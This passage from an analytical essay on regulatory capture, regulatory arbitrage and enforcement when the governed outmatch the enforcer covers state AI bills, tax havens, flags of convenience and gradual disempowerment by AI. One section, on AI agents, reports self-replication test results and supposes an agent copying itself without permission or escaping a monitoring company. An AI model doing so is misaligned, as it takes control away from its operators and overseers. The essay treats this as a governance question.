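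The evidence does not fully meet the test for capture. Consistent rules are a legitimate public aim, so a national standard is not in itself a shift away from the public interest. A ten-year ban on state AI laws, with no federal rule to replace them, would have been much harder to defend, but the Senate rejected it. The executive order gave companies some of what they wanted, but that doesn't prove lobbying produced it, because an administration can favour light regulation for its own reasons.

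### What happened to three state bills

Colorado is the closest of these cases to capture. The state passed an AI Act in 2024, and both xAI (Elon Musk's AI company) and the Justice Department sued over it. Before any court ruled, the legislature replaced the law, and the governor signed the new version on 14 May 2026. The new law relies mainly on giving people notice, and EPIC said it removed "many important safety and testing requirements".

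xAI challenged the law in court, and the state then weakened it. Because the federal government sued as well, the sequence of events doesn't show how much xAI's suit contributed. Interviews with legislators or drafting records might show whether legislators feared the company, the Justice Department or the cost of the original law. The claim that the public lost by the change comes from EPIC, which advocates strict rules, and someone who thought the original law unworkable would not accept it.

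In Utah, the known opponent of a proposed AI law was the White House. Republican state representative Doug Fiefia proposed HB 286, which would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report safety incidents within 15 days. A House committee approved it without dissent. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that on 12 February 2026 the White House wrote to the state Senate's leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable". The bill died in the Senate.

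That looks like a shift away from a stated public interest, but it is evidence of capture only if someone can show that companies prompted the letter. It also did Fiefia little political harm. In June he beat a sitting state senator in a primary by 69.5% to 30.5%, and he plans to bring the bill back.

Connecticut passed its law, SB 5, over the industry's objections. The trade group CCIA opposed the bill at a hearing in March 2026 and asked the governor to veto it in May, but he signed it. This is good evidence that CCIA could not dictate the outcome, but weaker evidence that the industry had no influence, because a company may win concessions while a bill is in committee and still oppose the remaining provisions.

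### A European code of practice

The EU AI Act makes the public interest easier to identify because its stated purpose includes a high level of protection for health, safety and fundamental rights. Companies helped draft a code of practice that explains how developers of general-purpose models can comply with the Act. Birhane and colleagues, citing critics of the code, say that each draft was weaker than the last, until protections for human rights became optional. They also accuse the European Commission of uncritically accepting the industry's calls to "simplify" the Act before it had fully taken effect.

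If this account is right, the code moved away from one of the law's stated aims while companies were taking part in the drafting. Showing that they caused the change would require comparing each draft with what they had asked for. Other participants, including governments that wanted to attract AI companies, may have wanted the same changes. Two of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed mentioned Cédric O, a former French official who had been critical of the technology industry. He later joined the French AI company Mistral and lobbied for an exemption from the Act that would have covered the company. His case shows how a company's interest and a government's wish for a national champion can become hard to separate.

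### Rules that companies write for themselves

On 29 September 2026, executives from OpenAI, Anthropic, Nvidia, xAI, Google and Meta signed a voluntary accord at the White House. Infobae reports that they promised internal controls, board supervision and outside audits, and that Trump called the accord "morally binding". No court can fine a company for breaking it, so the only deterrents are bad publicity and the risk that Congress might respond with a law.

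Companies can have good reasons to sign such promises. Wei and colleagues accept that self-regulation is often beneficial, and a company can change its own practices faster than a legislature can act. But several experts told them that voluntary commitments also set the agenda for regulation, by persuading policymakers that developers are already being careful. The accord's timing, in a quarter of record lobbying, proves little by itself, but the accord would support a case for capture if the government used it as a reason to drop binding rules.

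A company can easily change a rule that it wrote itself, as Anthropic did with its Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy, first published in 2023, sets out the safeguards Anthropic intends to apply as its models become more capable. In February 2026 Anthropic removed its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that the company wanted to avoid slowing down and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

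An example with invented numbers shows why a developer might do this. Suppose two developers both pause. Each loses 20 in business but avoids a risk, which is worth 50 to it, for a net gain of 30. If only one pauses, it loses 100 in business and gains 10 from lower risk, a net loss of 90. The other gains 60 in business and 10 from lower risk, a net gain of 70. Each does better by carrying on, whatever the other does, although both would prefer a joint pause to no pause. An outside enforcer could make both pause by imposing an expected penalty of more than 90 on any developer that carried on.

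By this reasoning, a company could drop its own pledge and still sincerely support a law that binds everyone. Anthropic's donations to Public First are consistent with sincere support, but also with an expectation that strict rules would hurt its rivals more than itself. Either way, removing the pledge was not regulatory capture, because no public rule changed and no regulator gave in.

If a law requires a developer only to publish a safety plan and follow it, the developer can avoid a violation by rewriting the plan first. A legislature can close this gap by specifying what the plan must at least contain and requiring the regulator's consent before a developer weakens it.

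## Governed parties that can move to another jurisdiction

A company that can't get a rule changed may be able to move somewhere the rule doesn't apply. Regulatory arbitrage means moving or restructuring an activity so that a weaker rule applies to it.

In the factory example, treating the waste costs 100 and dumping it brings an expected penalty of 160. Suppose the factory could also move to a country with no such rule, at a cost of 60. Moving is now its cheapest option, so it leaves. Raising the fine to 4,000 would not keep it from leaving, because the penalty doesn't apply once it has moved. But if moving also lost the factory its customers at home, worth 150, the total cost would be 210, and it would stay and treat its waste.

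A factory therefore complies only if complying costs less than breaking the rule and also less than leaving. The second requirement is

c < m + v + c′

where c is the cost of complying at home, m is the cost of moving, v is the value of whatever the factory loses by leaving, and c′ is the cost of following the new country's rules. If the new country had a weak rule that cost 30 to follow, and the factory could keep its customers, leaving would cost 90 and the factory would still go.

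The option to move limits how strict a rule can be. If moving costs a factory 60 and it loses nothing else by leaving, any rule that costs it more than 60 will drive it away. A company can also lobby for a weaker rule by threatening to leave. Its departure may not help the people the rule was meant to protect. If the factory moves a few miles upstream, across the border, the town it left loses the jobs and still gets the waste.

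### Races to weaker rules and to better ones

Suppose two countries each have one factory, which brings in 400 in wages and taxes. A factory that dumps untreated waste does 160 of harm to the country where it stands. If both countries require treatment, each gets 400. If only one drops the requirement, the other's factory moves there, and the lax country gets 2 × (400 − 160) = 480 while the strict one gets nothing. Each country does better by dropping its rule, whatever the other does, so both drop it and end up with 240, an outcome economists call a race to the bottom.

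The race doesn't always start. If a factory brought in only 300, a country that was the only one to drop its rule would get 2 × (300 − 160) = 280, less than the 300 it had. But if half the pollution drifted over the border, the country would get 2 × (300 − 80) = 440, and would again gain by dropping its rule. Races are therefore most likely where a mobile business is worth a lot and much of the harm falls on foreigners.

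Charles Tiebout took a more hopeful view of competition in *A Pure Theory of Local Expenditures* (1956). He imagined households choosing among towns with different taxes and services. Families who want good schools and will pay for them settle in one town, people who prefer low taxes settle in another, and a town that wastes money loses residents. This works only if people can move easily, know what each town offers and have many towns to choose from, and if one town's policies do not affect its neighbours.

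In Tiebout's model, the households that move also pay the taxes and use the services. A factory owner who moves to a country with looser pollution rules saves the cost of treating wastewater, while other people drink the water, so his choice of country is weak evidence of which rule is better. Competition is more likely to improve rules when the party that moves also bears the harm, as when savers look for a country that supervises its banks well.

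### Banks that lend abroad

Weak rules could attract banks by letting them take more risks, or deter them by making borrowers less likely to repay. Houston, Lin and Ma (2012), in *Regulatory Arbitrage and International Bank Flows*, studied lending and investment by banks from 26 countries in 120 others between 1996 and 2007. These holdings grew by an average of 2.89% a year. Other things being equal, growth was 2.25 to 2.61 percentage points higher in the country with the fewest restrictions on what banks may do than in the country with the most. An independent bank supervisor was associated with growth 1.25 percentage points lower.

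Differences in regulation had a much larger effect on where banks moved money when the receiving country had an advanced economy and strong protection for property and creditors. Weak rules alone were not enough to attract money. Banks seem to want light supervision of themselves and firm enforcement against their borrowers.

A country might also loosen its rules because foreign money is arriving, which would produce the same pattern. Houston and colleagues found similar results when they compared changes in rules with changes in lending, and when they allowed for each country's growth prospects. They acknowledge that these checks can't entirely rule out the reverse explanation, but the similar results make it likely that banks were responding to the rules.

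It is less clear whether this did harm. Taboada (2015), in *Regulatory Arbitrage and Cross-Border Bank Acquisitions*, describes research with Andrew Karolyi on banks that buy foreign banks. The buyers tended to come from countries with stricter rules than those in the acquired banks' countries, and Karolyi concludes that not all regulatory arbitrage is a cause for concern. A buyer from a strict country might be escaping its own regulator, but it might also bring better management to a badly supervised bank. Both explanations fit this pattern, so it would help to know whether the acquired banks took more risks under their new owners.

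### Ships and their flags

A ship is mainly subject to the law of the country that registers it, whose flag it flies, so its owner can change jurisdiction by registering it in another country, without changing its route. Many registries accept foreign owners with few nationality requirements. Critics call the flags of such registries "flags of convenience."

*Maritime and other transport* (2026), published by the UN's trade and development agency (UNCTAD), reports that the registers of Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands held about 45% of the world fleet's carrying capacity at the start of 2026. Greek companies own more capacity than those of any other country, but the newspaper To Vima reports that 4,555 of their 5,124 ships (89%) flew foreign flags in January 2025.

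These figures show how readily owners change flags when doing so is cheap. The ships aren't necessarily less safe, since an owner may choose a flag for its taxes or crew-hiring rules.

A ship has to call at ports, and a country can inspect and detain a ship in its ports whatever flag it flies. An owner who depends on European customers therefore can't escape European inspectors by registering in Liberia. Port inspection works less well against the "shadow fleet", ships that evade sanctions and can avoid strict ports. *The Top Registries and Ship Owning Nations of the World* reports that this fleet and "flag-hopping" between registries both grew rapidly as sanctions and regulation tightened.

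### Profits and the global minimum tax

Companies can move profits between countries even more easily than they can change a ship's flag. A German subsidiary can pay an Irish one a royalty for a patent, which lowers the group's profit in Germany and raises it in Ireland. Tax authorities require subsidiaries to charge each other what unrelated companies would pay, but that price is hard to determine for a patent that nobody else uses.

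In *The Missing Profits of Nations*, Tørsløv, Wier and Zucman (2022) compared profits with wages to estimate how much profit multinationals shift to tax havens. In 2015, foreign companies in Ireland reported about $8 of profit for every dollar they paid in wages, many times the ratio for local companies. They treated such excess profits as shifted and estimated that 36% of the profits multinationals made outside their home countries were moved to tax havens. The average corporate tax rate worldwide fell from 49% in 1985 to 24% in 2018. This looks like a race to the bottom, although Tørsløv and colleagues count tax competition as only one of its causes.

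Gidron, Wier and Zucman, in *Global profit shifting, 1975–2023*, put the share of profits shifted at 34% in 2023, or $1,038 billion. The share had fallen slightly, and the decline came entirely from American companies, after the United States cut its own tax rate and penalised some kinds of shifting. Among other companies, the share rose from 27% in 2018 to 31% in 2023. Governments had been trying to police the prices subsidiaries charge each other, but a company that found a way round the checks still gained as much from shifting as before.

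The global minimum tax, which countries began to apply in 2024, reduces the gain from moving profits to a low-tax country. A group with annual revenue above €750 million owes a top-up if it pays less than 15% tax on its profits in a country. For example, such a group might pay lawyers and accountants 12 to move 100 of profit from a country that taxes it at 25% to one that taxes it at 5%. Without the minimum tax, the move saves 20 in tax, for a net gain of 8. With it, the move saves only 10, which is less than the fees.

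The tax also weakens a haven's reason to keep its taxes low, because if the haven doesn't collect the top-up, another government can. Under the rules described in GGI Global Alliance's *Cross-border Tax Planning After OECD Pillar Two* (2026), the low-tax country may collect it first. If it doesn't, the parent company's country can, and if that country doesn't either, a backstop rule lets other countries do so. Ireland received more shifted profits than any other country in 2023, and it expects its top-up tax to bring in €5 billion next year and €3 billion a year in the longer term, according to The Irish Times' *OECD ‘top-up’ corporate tax to deliver €5bn boost to exchequer next year* (2026).

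The early results of the global minimum tax are encouraging but modest. *MNE responses to the Global Minimum Tax*, a study from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which coordinated the tax, compared companies just above the revenue threshold with companies just below it. Tax rates rose for the companies above the threshold, with no clear fall in their investment or employment. These are the smallest companies the tax covers, so the largest may have responded differently. Thomas reported for Reuters that the tax raised an estimated €79 billion to €109 billion in its first year, below earlier projections.

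Adam Michel of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, thinks it is too early to rule out damage to investment. In *Global Minimum Tax Shortfall Undercuts OECD's Own Selling Points* (2026), he points out that the study found tax rates rose by only 1.7 percentage points, and calculates from other research that this could eventually cut investment by about 8%. He also notes that rates rose most for companies whose home country taxed their foreign profits, so governments might have achieved much the same by acting alone. But if a government acts alone, a company can move its headquarters, a problem the backstop rule is meant to address.

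The OECD (2026) estimates that the tax will cut profit shifting by 22.6% to 44.6% compared with a world without it. If the 2023 share fell by that much, 19% to 26% of foreign profits would still go to havens. The OECD estimate is a model projection, and Gidron and colleagues' series ends just before the tax began.

### The minimum tax in 2026

Of the 147 countries and territories that developed the global minimum tax, more than 60 now apply it. In January 2026 the 147 agreed to exempt groups with an American parent from both the charge collected by the parent's country and the backstop charge collected by other countries. Mayer Brown's *OECD Pillar Two side by side system and new safe harbors* (2026) says the official reason is that American law already taxes these groups' profits enough. Low-tax countries can still collect their own top-up from American companies. Ireland's finance bill,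 which parliament should pass before the end of the year, keeps this top-up, according to The Legal 500's *Irish Finance Bill* (2026).

The exemption makes the tax less secure. If a haven chose not to collect a top-up from an American group, no other country could collect it under these rules, although the United States might take some of it under its own rules. Milin and Georges, in *The OECD’s “Side-by-Side” System Preserves, But Weakens, the Global Minimum Tax*, still prefer this arrangement to abandoning the tax.

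Countries have also found other ways to compete. *Impact of the Global Minimum Tax on Domestic Tax Legislation* (Koch, Ostermann and Spengel, 2026) reports that low-tax countries now offer incentives for real activity and special regimes designed to fit the new rules. Some of this is an improvement, because a country gains more from a company's laboratory than from its registration alone. But a subsidy can also return to a company the money that the top-up tax collects from it. *OECD Releases New Pillar Two Guidance* (Mondaq, 2026) reports that members will soon review each other's laws, which until now each country has assessed for itself.

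### Choosing a remedy

A rule tied to market access applies to everything sold in a country, wherever the seller is based. It raises v, the value a company loses by leaving. In the factory example, the home market must be worth more than 40 for the factory to comply, because treatment costs 100 and moving already costs 60. Large economies can meet this condition far more often than small ones. A country must also be able to check how a product was made, since waste dumped abroad leaves no trace in a shipment of steel.

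Common minimum standards raise c′, the cost of following the rules elsewhere. They suit harms that cross borders, but each country may want to cheat. In the two-country example, a treaty requiring treatment would give each country 400, and either could gain 80 by secretly letting factories dump. The minimum tax is unusually good at discouraging cheating because other governments profit when one country is lenient. Pollution treaties lack this incentive, so someone must impose a penalty. Voluntary standards are weaker still. UNCTAD's *Review of maritime transport 2025* (2025) describes work on non-binding guidelines for registering ships, but a registry that earns fees from careless owners has little reason to follow them.

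An enforcer that controls a scarce input can put pressure on a company that sells nothing in the enforcer's market. If only two countries made a catalyst that every treatment-free factory needed, they could refuse to supply it. They would have to act together, and the threat would weaken as other suppliers or substitutes appeared.

Liability can also follow the owner. If the owner of a factory abroad lives in the home country, a court there could fine her 400 for the factory's dumping. The court must know who she is and have power over her or her assets. Owners can be hard to identify. For example, UNCTAD limits its ship ownership statistics to larger vessels because the true owners of smaller ones are not always known. Owners can also emigrate, so this remedy works best on people and companies with strong reasons to stay.

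### AI developers

An AI developer can respond to a strict rule by withholding a product from one market without moving its staff or computers. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a study by the AI governance research group GovAI, examined 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. It found that 11% reached the EU later than the United States, or never reached it. EU Tech Loop's summary of the study, *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe*, names data protection law as a cause. GovAI had to infer companies' reasons from public sources, so the share of delays caused by regulation is less certain than the number of delays.

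Companies have an interest in blaming the rules for delayed launches in Europe. CEPA, a think tank, reports that companies describe the delays as prudence, while many European policymakers suspect them of trying to undermine the law. Either motive would produce the same delay. A late product is better evidence that the rule mattered if it was changed to meet the law than if it arrives unchanged. *No downside for EU consumers from blocking tech giants' AI tools* (Kroet, 2025) reports that civil society groups said Europeans were not missing out.

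In June 2026 Apple withheld its new assistant, Siri AI, from iPhones and iPads in the EU. Bloomberg's *Apple Delays Siri AI in EU, Says Regulators Won’t Engage* (2026) reports Apple's claim that the European Commission had accepted none of its proposals for complying with the Digital Markets Act, a law on competition in digital services. Apple still sells iPhones in Europe, so it gave up only a small part of the market. Suppose selling phones in Europe is worth 150 to a company, the assistant adds 20, and changing the assistant to comply would cost 100. The company would comply if its only alternative were to leave Europe, but it can instead withhold the assistant and lose only 20.

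The Commission has more leverage over services that people already use. In 2026 it ordered Meta to restore rival AI assistants' access to WhatsApp free of charge. *Reaching tipping point*, by the law firm Hausfeld, says that Meta will appeal and risks fines of up to 10% of turnover if it doesn't comply. Meta could avoid the order by withdrawing WhatsApp from Europe, but it would lose all of WhatsApp's users there.

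A rule can sometimes achieve its purpose even if a developer responds by withholding its product from the jurisdiction. If the rule protects Europeans' personal data, an assistant that never reaches Europe can't misuse that data. But a rule meant to stop a model from helping with cyberattacks fails if the developer releases the model everywhere else, because the attacker can be anywhere. The threat of losing access to the European market then protects Europeans only if that market is valuable enough to change how the developer builds the model for everyone.

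A developer in the United States could also move to a state with weaker rules. Moving would help little if the first state's law applied to any model offered to its residents, since the developer would also have to give up its customers there to escape the law. A law that applied only to companies with offices in the state would be much easier to escape.

Developers can easily choose another site before they build a data centre, but a finished one is very hard to move. If choosing another site costs a developer 10 and moving a finished data centre costs 500, a rule that costs 100 will drive away new projects but not existing ones. A state may be tempted to promise light rules and tighten them once the building is finished. Developers who foresee this will want guarantees, or will spread their data centres across several states. Rules that depend on where the model's customers or owner are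 located avoid the problem, because the location of the computers no longer matters.

### AI agents

For an AI agent, moving may mean running a copy on another server. Its operator can rent one abroad in minutes, so m might be 1 instead of 60. A rule that costs the operator 100 will hold only if the operator would lose something else by leaving, such as a bank account, a licence or customers who deal only with registered agents.

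Even that may not be enough, because copying an agent does not remove the original. One copy can obey the rules at home and keep its customers while another breaks them abroad, and the operator gains from both. An enforcer has to either link the copies, which is difficult for the reasons given earlier about agent identity, or make the operator liable for what all of them do. If the operator has no assets within reach, companies that sell computing power may be the only ones able to intervene.

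An agent might also copy itself without its operator's permission. In 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute reported results from RepliBench, which tests models on separate parts of this task in controlled settings. Models managed many of the parts but struggled with others, including passing identity checks and keeping copies running reliably. The institute concluded that the models did not then pose a credible threat of self-replication, but warned that they were improving quickly.

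That conclusion applies to models more than a year old, and the Anthropic research of October 2026 that Blycha and colleagues cite suggests that the barrier is weakening. Success at separate steps still doesn't show that a model could escape from a company that was monitoring it, and failure may be due to the tools the evaluators provided. For now, it is simpler for an operator to deliberately run a copy abroad, which requires no unusual ability from the agent.

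## When the governed are stronger than the enforcer

If an inspector catches a company that has no reason to move abroad, the company may refuse to pay the fine. It can hide documents, fight the fine in court for ten years, or put armed guards at the gate. The regulator has de jure power over the company, meaning power assigned by formal institutions such as constitutions and laws. To collect the fine, it also needs enough de facto power, such as money, force or organisation.

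### A contest over the fine

Economists describe such struggles with a contest function, a formula that turns each side's resources into its chance of winning. In the simplest version, the chance of winning equals the side's share of total resources:

enforcer's chance of winning = E / (E + V)

Here E is the enforcer's resources and V is the violator's. Suppose the factory resists every fine and has as many resources as the enforcer. The enforcer still detects dumping with probability 0.4, but now collects the fine only half the time:

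0.4 × 0.5 × 400 = 80

The shortfall is the same as when half the penalties missed the right AI agent, so the factory dumps. To deter dumping, the enforcer must again succeed at least five times in eight, which here requires at least five-thirds of the factory's resources, for example 100 against the factory's 60.

The threshold doesn't include the cost of resisting. If a fight costs the factory 50 whether it wins or loses, being caught costs it 200 + 50 on average. The expected penalty is then 0.4 × 250 = 100, and equal resources are just enough. An enforcer can therefore gain as much by making resistance expensive as by hiring more lawyers.

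Only the resources each side commits to the fight matter. A tax authority is larger than almost any company it audits, but it may have two lawyers on a case where the company has forty. The formula is also crude, because it gives a side with a tenth of its opponent's resources one chance in eleven of winning, while in some conflicts a small advantage is decisive. In those conflicts, the enforcer would need only slightly more resources than the factory has.

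A bigger problem is that the factory can respond. If the legislature raises the enforcer's budget from 60 to 100 and the factory still spends 60, the rule holds. If the factory then raises its own spending to 100, the expected penalty falls back to 80.

### How an elite can undo a reform

Acemoglu and Robinson (2006), in *Persistence of Power, Elites and Institutions*, model this kind of response in a society with a few landowners and many workers. The rule at stake concerns wages. Either landowners compete for workers, or they use political power to hold wages down and keep the difference. Each period has four steps:

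1. Each landowner decides how much to spend on de facto power, such as lobbying, bribes or paramilitary forces.
2. Chance determines how well the workers organise.
3. The stronger side chooses the wage rule, and also whether the next period will be a democracy.
4. Landowners and workers produce and trade under the chosen rule.

The two sides' power is

landowners: φ × Z

workers: ω + η

Z is the landowners' total spending and φ is the power that each unit of spending buys. The workers' organisation, ω, varies by chance. The last term, η, is the de jure power that democracy gives the workers, and is zero in a dictatorship. The workers spend nothing on power because there are too many of them to overcome free riding.

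Each landowner spends until one more unit would bring him only one unit of expected gain. That gain is the increase in his side's chance of winning, multiplied by what winning is worth to him. Winning is worth the same in a democracy as in a dictatorship, because under either regime it brings low wages now and a dictatorship next period. Landowners therefore end up with the same chance of winning in both regimes, but in a democracy they must spend enough extra to cancel η.

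Suppose ten landowners spend 50 between them in a dictatorship, and each unit of spending buys one unit of power. If democracy gives the workers 20 units of power, the landowners will spend 70, or 2 more each. Low wages are then exactly as likely as they were under the dictatorship. The landowners are worse off by the extra 20 they spend, and the workers are no better paid.

Acemoglu and Robinson call this result invariance, and it requires several conditions:

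- Democracy adds a fixed amount to the workers' power.
- Each unit of the landowners' spending buys the same amount of power, however much they have already spent and whichever regime they live in.
- The winners can change the wage rule at once, and can change the political regime just as easily.
- Landowners find it worth spending something on power in both regimes.

If democracy makes bribery less effective, or if laws already passed delay the return of low wages, landowners offset only part of the reform. Low wages are then less likely in a democracy than in a dictatorship, but still possible. A partial offset is more believable than a full one because it does not require an exact balance.

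The model also implies that a modest reform can backfire. With a moderate increase in η, landowners lose more under democracy, so they spend so much to prevent it that they win more often. A large enough increase can make them stop trying to prevent it, after which democracy is permanent. Acemoglu and Robinson warn that the first effect depends on the same special assumptions as invariance, so it would be a poor reason to reject a modest reform.

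Other predictions are more robust. Landowners are more likely to keep control when there are few of them, when low wages are worth a lot to them, and when they care about the distant future. A reformer can therefore weaken their resistance by reducing what they stand to gain. If workers can earn a decent living in a nearby town, for example, no political victory will let landowners push wages far below that level.

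### Captured democracy

Acemoglu and Robinson call a democracy captured when elections continue but the economic rules suit the elite. Their model produces this outcome under three conditions. First, abolishing democracy takes more power than controlling the wage rule. Second, workers value democracy for its own sake, so they keep choosing it even when it does not raise their pay. Third, large surges in the workers' strength are less likely than small ones.

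Low wages are then more likely in a democracy than in a dictatorship. A dictatorship is already hard to change, so landowners gain little by spending more to defend it. In a democracy, spending more improves their chance of overthrowing the regime. They often spend too little to overthrow it but enough to control wages. Without the third condition, landowners may still control wages in a democracy, but perhaps no more often than in a dictatorship.

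In Colombia, for example, the Liberal and Conservative parties first competed in 1850 and have kept other parties out for most of the time since, through fraud, power-sharing agreements and violence. In 1986 a new party, the Unión Patriótica, won 14 seats in Congress. Amnesty International reported the murder of more than 500 of the party's members, and by 1988 the party had been wiped out.

Acemoglu and Robinson also cite research showing that 48 Central American presidents descended from a single conquistador, Cristóbal de Alfaro. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, since a man who arrived in the sixteenth century could have many descendants by now, most of them without power.

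### The American South after the Civil War

Southern planters lost a great deal of de jure power when slavery was abolished in 1865 and freed slaves gained the vote soon afterwards. Yet the South kept its plantations and its badly paid, badly educated workforce, as Acemoglu and Robinson describe in *The Persistence and Change of Institutions in the Americas*. Income per head in the South fell from about 70% of the national average before the Civil War to about half, and stayed there until the 1940s.

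Many of the same families remained in charge after the Civil War. The historian Jonathan Wiener traced 236 leading planter families from 1850 in five Alabama counties. By his count, 110 of them were still in the elite in 1860, and 101 in 1870. Eighteen of the 25 planters with the most land in 1870 came from families that had been in the elite before the war.

Planters had several ways of controlling their former slaves. In 1865 Alabama's legislature passed a vagrancy law and a law against "enticing" workers away from their employers. Planters used Ku Klux Klan violence to keep Black workers in the cotton fields. They also kept their land, because President Andrew Johnson vetoed a plan to give freed slaves 40 acres each. Later, southern states used poll taxes and literacy tests to take the vote from Black citizens and many poor whites.

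The timing suggests that the enforcer's strength mattered. While the Union Army remained in the South, Republican politicians could compete for office and make some social changes. After the soldiers left in 1877, the old elite regained control, even though the constitutional amendments protecting freed slaves were still in force.

The system broke down in the mid-twentieth century, when several things changed together. Black workers left the South in large numbers from the 1940s, and cotton-picking machines made cheap labour less valuable to the planters. The civil rights movement and the Voting Rights Act of 1965 then made it harder for planters to control politics. In the model, the machines reduced landowners' gains from power, while the new laws made their spending on it less effective.

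Acemoglu and Robinson use this history to illustrate their model, not to test it. Their central prediction is that an elite spends more on de facto power after a reform, but they have no measure of what planters spent before and after the war. Some of the planters' methods, such as literacy tests, also relied on de jure power that they had regained. The case is good evidence that a new right to vote can fail when the old elite keeps its land and its means of violence, but it cannot show whether the planters cancelled the reform completely.

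Some historians see less continuity. C. Vann Woodward found much more change in the southern elite after the war than Wiener did. Acemoglu and Robinson reply that studies of other counties in Alabama and Georgia, and of North Carolina, found persistence similar to what Wiener found. Gavin Wright objects that the planters changed from "laborlords", whose wealth was mostly in slaves, to landlords. Acemoglu and Robinson accept this, but answer that a system of cheap, controlled labour survived the end of slavery.

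That defence is fair, but it shows how little the theory covers. A family that no owner could sell or separate had gained a great deal, even if its wages stayed low.

### Bargains while power is shifting

Fighting wastes resources, so two sides that agree on who would probably win should be able to settle. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon explained why they may fight anyway. A side that is growing stronger cannot credibly promise to keep today's terms once it no longer has to, so the other side may prefer to fight while it still can. Robert Powell developed the argument in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006).

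Imagine that an enforcer and a company must divide 100 a year for two years. A fight costs each of them 10, and the winner takes everything from then on. The enforcer would win with probability 0.8 this year, but only 0.2 next year because the company is growing. If it fights now, it can expect

0.8 × 200 − 10 = 150

The company would gladly promise the enforcer 80 a year, which would give the enforcer 160 and leave the company 40, more than the 30 it could expect from a fight. But next year the enforcer could expect only 0.2 × 100 − 10 = 10 from fighting, so the company would have no reason to give it more than 10. Even if the company handed over the whole 100 this year, the enforcer would get only 110 in total. The enforcer therefore fights now, although both sides would prefer the deal.

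An enforcer that expects to become weaker thus has a reason to act early and harshly, and a growing company has a reason to hide its growth. The deal could hold if the company deposited next year's 80 in advance with someone it could not overpower. Slower growth would also help. If the enforcer still had a 0.7 chance of winning next year, it could expect 60 from fighting then, and the company could satisfy it by paying 90 this year and 60 the next.

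### How Parliament bound the English Crown

A king who borrows for a war has a similar problem. He needs the money now, but no court can make him repay it after the war. In *Constitutions and Commitment* (1989), the economic historian Douglass North and the political scientist Barry Weingast argued that England solved this problem after the Glorious Revolution of 1688, when Parliament replaced James II with William and Mary.

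Parliament gained firm control of taxation, and the king later lost the power to dismiss judges at will. He regularly needed money from Parliament, and many of its members wanted the government to honour its debts. Parliament had also just helped remove a king, so its threats were believable. According to North and Weingast, the interest rate on the government's long-term loans fell from 14% in 1693 to 3% by the 1730s.

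Acemoglu and Robinson count the 1688 settlement in England as an effective reform because it changed both legal and practical power at once. It gave Parliament new rights, and Parliament's supporters had the money and organisation to defend them.

Later research casts doubt on how much the new rules achieved by themselves. If property had suddenly become safer, investors should have accepted lower returns on it, but Gregory Clark's *The Political Foundations of Modern Economic Growth* (1996) found no such change around 1688. Nathan Sussman and Yishay Yafeh, in *Institutional Reforms, Financial Development and Sovereign Debt* (2006), found that the government's borrowing costs stayed high for decades and rose and fell with wars. David Stasavage's *Public Debt and the Birth of the Democratic State* (2003) stresses party politics, arguing that lenders had more confidence when the Whigs, the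 party closest to them, were in power.

These findings are evidence against the idea that a new constitution reassured lenders at once. They fit better with the narrower claim that a strong ruler keeps a promise as long as he depends on people who would lose if he broke it. Someone designing a rule for a powerful company could ask what the company will need again next year, who supplies it, and whether those suppliers care about the rule.

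### When strength alone decides

Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein removed that dependence in *Equilibrium in the Jungle* (2007). They rank everyone by strength and let each person take, without loss, anything that a weaker person holds. Each person can consume only a limited amount. The society is in equilibrium when nobody wants to take anything from anyone weaker.

Suppose three people must divide three houses among themselves. The strongest takes her favourite, the second strongest chooses from the other two, and the weakest gets what is left. Economists would call this outcome efficient, because no exchange of houses could make one person better off without making another worse off. They often praise markets for the same property. Piccione and Rubinstein's comparison shows that efficiency alone cannot justify a distribution, because a distribution can be efficient even when the strong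 have taken what they wanted.

No fine can deter the strongest person in the jungle, because her chance of punishment is zero. But the model leaves out alliances and production, both of which protect weaker people in practice. Weaker people can join forces against her. They would also stop building houses that someone stronger was going to take, so the strongest person would be sensible to leave the builders enough to keep them working.

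### When institutions need people less

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that governments and economies treat people fairly well partly because they need them, and that AI could remove this need. People influence institutions explicitly, by voting or choosing what to buy, and implicitly, because institutions cannot run without human work. Kulveit and colleagues think the implicit influence is easy to overlook because no one has seen a society without it.

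A government currently depends on its citizens in at least three ways. They pay taxes, so the government has a reason to keep them educated and productive. They serve as soldiers and police, who can refuse an order to shoot at a crowd. They work as officials and judges, who use discretion when they apply the law. If AI systems did most of their work, the government would lose less by ignoring its citizens.

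If a government collects 80% of its revenue from workers, a general strike could cost it up to 80%. If AI companies came to pay 90% and workers 10%, the same strike would cost it at most 10%. Citizens would keep their de jure power, the vote, but have much less de facto power to make the government respect the result. The planters, by contrast, had lost de jure power and used de facto power to get it back.

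In this scenario, companies and governments replace people with AI because competitors who do so get ahead, and no AI system has to rebel or even break a rule. Companies can then use their profits from automation to lobby for more automation. The result might be relative disempowerment, in which people remain comfortable but have little say, or absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to afford land, energy and food.

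The closest existing evidence comes from rentier states, which are funded largely by income such as oil revenue. Kulveit and colleagues note that such states depend less on their citizens and can become less responsive to them. However, Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so a state's source of income does not by itself determine whether it stays responsive to its citizens. Good institutions may survive if they are already strong when the money arrives.

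### Objections to gradual disempowerment

Some critics think people will keep control through politics. Arbel and colleagues point out that humans will still be able to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) observes that people routinely delegate decisions while keeping ways to change the objectives and the rules, so dependence need not mean disempowerment. Shareholders do this when they hire managers, but their power to dismiss a manager depends on courts and banks recognising the dismissal. The right to vote or regulate also needs somebody to uphold it, and Kulveit and colleagues worry that the people who do so now may be replaced.

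In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) complains that gradual scenarios show society heading towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. They include feedback that makes matters worse, but leave out the strikes, protests and new political movements that might stop the process. This is a serious gap, given how often workers and voters have resisted new technology. Kulveit and colleagues had already argued, however, that automated surveillance and policing could make protest ineffective.

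Both could be right about different periods. Resistance is most likely to succeed while workers can still halt production and soldiers can still refuse orders. In Fearon's terms, the public is the declining side, so it has good reason to demand binding guarantees early. But it may not if the change is slow and life is getting more comfortable.

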